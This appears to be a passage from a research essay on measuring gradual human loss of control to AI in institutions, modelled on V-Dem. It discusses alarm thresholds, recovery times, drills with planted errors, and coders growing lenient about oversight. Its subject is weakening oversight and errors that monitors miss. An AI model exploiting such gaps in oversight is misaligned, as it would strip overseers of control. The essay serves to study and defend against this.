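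This threshold is not ready for use in an index. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget in four fields, fitting one number to one observed decline in each, which can't test whether skill collapses suddenly or fades smoothly. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but used internet adoption in place of delegation to AI. The average score in richer countries fell from 500 to 472 over 19 years, far short of a collapse. By their measure of K, based on test scores, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so a warning threshold of 0.85 would have been exceeded in every profession since then.

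Park and colleagues also make recovery look harder than their model's equations imply. They put the recovery time from zero skill at roughly 100/α, which they consider too long for any institution to plan for. But if people stop delegating completely, regaining half of full skill takes about 4.6/α by the first equation, less than a twentieth as long. Reaching that level from a quarter of full skill would take 1.1/α. In the model, people stay dependent because AI outperforms them while they relearn, so they go back to delegating. A measure of recoverability should therefore capture whether an institution could tolerate poor performance for long enough to relearn the job.

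*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* estimates how long a loss would take. In its simulation, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have better procedures for contesting decisions. These figures depend on a threshold that nobody has measured, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Control might also fail without a warning in the average score. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk that builds through many interacting systems until a critical event. In closely connected systems, small faults can combine into a large failure even when every part works as intended. One society with a score of 0.7 could therefore be safe while another with the same score is precarious.

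### Scoring at the pace of AI

V-Dem publishes each year's scores the following March, so a change in January 2026 will appear 14 months later. AI can change a great deal in that time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The amount of computing that leading models need to match the best human expert's result has halved about every three months since December 2025.

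At that rate it would grow 16-fold between two annual scores. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, implies about 5-fold to 130-fold growth over the same period. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, or about 1.8-fold a year, and its growth did not speed up. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to check and need only one processor, so progress on larger and messier research may be slower.

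Neither figure measures how fast people lose control. An agency can take years to buy a system, change its procedures and let its staff go, but its supplier can replace the model overnight. Reviewers who were good at catching the old model's obvious mistakes may miss the subtler ones of its successor. A score for human oversight therefore becomes outdated whenever the system changes.

V-Dem's data format could handle this. It records election indicators on the date of the election and lets coders enter the exact day of other changes. A control project could likewise ask for a new rating whenever an institution replaces its model, cuts its reviewers or has a serious incident.

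Asking every coder every month would add less information than twelve independent ratings a year, because each coder might just repeat the same opinion. Drills and planted errors produce new evidence each time, so they are better suited to frequent measurement.

The five-year wait in V-Dem's dating rule follows the electoral cycle and has no obvious equivalent for AI. Edgell and colleagues' rule for confirming a democratic breakdown is more useful, because an election held under autocratic conditions can be enough to confirm it before the five years are up. A drill in which staff try to take over from the system could serve the same purpose for AI. If they failed, that would confirm the loss of control without five more years of scores.

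### False alarms and late alarms

A project that reacts to small changes will catch more real declines early but also raise more false alarms. Suppose it scores 100 institutions every quarter on a scale from 0 to 1, all starting at a known level of 0.80. Ninety stay there, and ten lose 0.02 a quarter. Each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04.

If one score 0.05 below the start is enough for an alarm, a stable institution has a Φ(−0.05 / 0.04) = 10.6 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter. Over four quarters, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.894⁴, or 36 percent. The table gives the expected results for this rule and three stricter ones:

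| Alarm rule | False alarms in the first year | Real declines caught in the first year | Quarter by which it has caught half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarterly score at least 0.05 below the start | 32.4 | 9.6 | 2nd |
| Two such quarterly scores in a row | 2.8 | 5.5 | 4th |
| One quarterly score at least 0.10 below the start | 2.2 | 4.7 | 5th |
| One yearly score at least 0.10 below the start | 0.6 | 3.1 | 8th |

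The yearly rule raises almost no false alarms, but by the time it has caught half of the declines, those institutions have lost 0.16. Acting on one low score instead of waiting for two in a row catches about four more declines in the first year but raises about 30 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a decline is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. A late alarm does more harm the more slowly an institution could recover, so a project should use a more sensitive rule for institutions with poor recovery scores.

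The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. V-Dem's near misses and watchlist are useful because they draw attention to possible declines without declaring them. A control project could similarly respond to one low score with a drill, and restrict the AI system only if the staff failed it. Suppose the drill's results are correct nine times out of ten. Among the 42 institutions with an early alarm, drills would confirm 8.6 real declines and 3.2 false alarms. This catches far more declines in the first year than waiting for a second low score, with almost as few false alarms.

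A drill is also better than a second score because coders' errors often persist. The table assumes that each quarter's error is independent of the last. If the same coders misjudge an institution twice for the same reason, the second low score does not confirm the first.

Raising too many alarms would do lasting harm. Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" over minor events could make people dismiss loss of control as speculation. If a project raised too few alarms, the error would be harder to notice because nobody can count the declines it missed.

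The project should publish its rules before it collects any scores. V-Dem's researchers could choose thresholds that fitted the known histories of countries. A control project has no such histories, so its researchers might be tempted to adjust the thresholds until the results looked plausible, and AI companies and governments would have reasons to ask for changes. The project can publish results for several thresholds if it names them all in advance.

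A disempowerment metric should also keep a record of every alarm. V-Dem lets coders change past ratings when they learn something new, which makes the historical data more accurate but can remove a decline that earlier versions showed. Alarms that later data contradict are evidence of how often the rule for raising them is wrong.

### When coders grow used to delegation

Little and Meng suspect that the experts who rate democracies have become stricter, which would make democracy appear to decline even if it were stable. For AI, the opposite error seems more likely. People who have worked with AI systems for years may come to think that a quick glance is a proper review. If the experts who rate human control come to think so too, their scores could stay level while that control falls.

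V-Dem's model would not detect this, because it assumes that each coder's cut-points are fixed. If the true level of oversight fell from 0.5 to −0.1 and every coder lowered all their cut-points by 0.6, the probability of each answer would not change, and neither would the index.

Repeating the same vignettes would reveal the change. The project could reuse the two invented offices from the previous section, since the facts about them never change. Suppose 40 coders give the benefits agency an average of 1.0 in 2027, and the same coders give it 1.5 in 2031. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average rise of 0.5 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 0.8, so the coders have almost certainly become more lenient. With only five coders, the result could easily be chance. The project would therefore have to combine coders from many institutions to measure a shift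 they share. It could then shift the model's cut-points by the same amount and recalculate the scores.

A check for drift needs a small, fixed set of vignettes that every coder rates every year. V-Dem's current vignettes would not be enough, because coders may skip them and V-Dem replaces the ones that work badly.

Coders might remember their earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent. The project could change details that don't matter, such as the name of the agency, or compare people who see the vignette for the first time in different years. New recruits in 2031 would have no old answers to remember, but they would have grown used to AI along with everyone else.

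A higher rating could be justified if coders had learned that auditing a random sample works better than they used to think. Greater trust in the AI system would not justify one, because coders are supposed to answer the question on the assumption that the system has made serious errors. The project should therefore record the facts behind each rating, as Maerz and Weidmann propose for V-Dem. A later reader could then check whether coders rated the same facts 2 in 2027 and 3 in 2031.

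Vignettes still wouldn't show whether habit has led coders to stop looking for problems in the real institutions they rate, because a vignette gives them all the facts. Such a lapse is a likely explanation if vignette ratings stay constant and real scores stay high while reviewers catch fewer and fewer planted errors.

People may also change what they want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* judges outcomes by a person's original goals and leaves changes in those goals to future work. If citizens in 2035 no longer want a say in how an AI system sets their taxes, they will have lost control by 2026 standards but may not feel any loss. A project could report scores by both standards, but only if it collects ratings now, because people in 2035 may no longer be able to say how strictly they would have judged in 2026.
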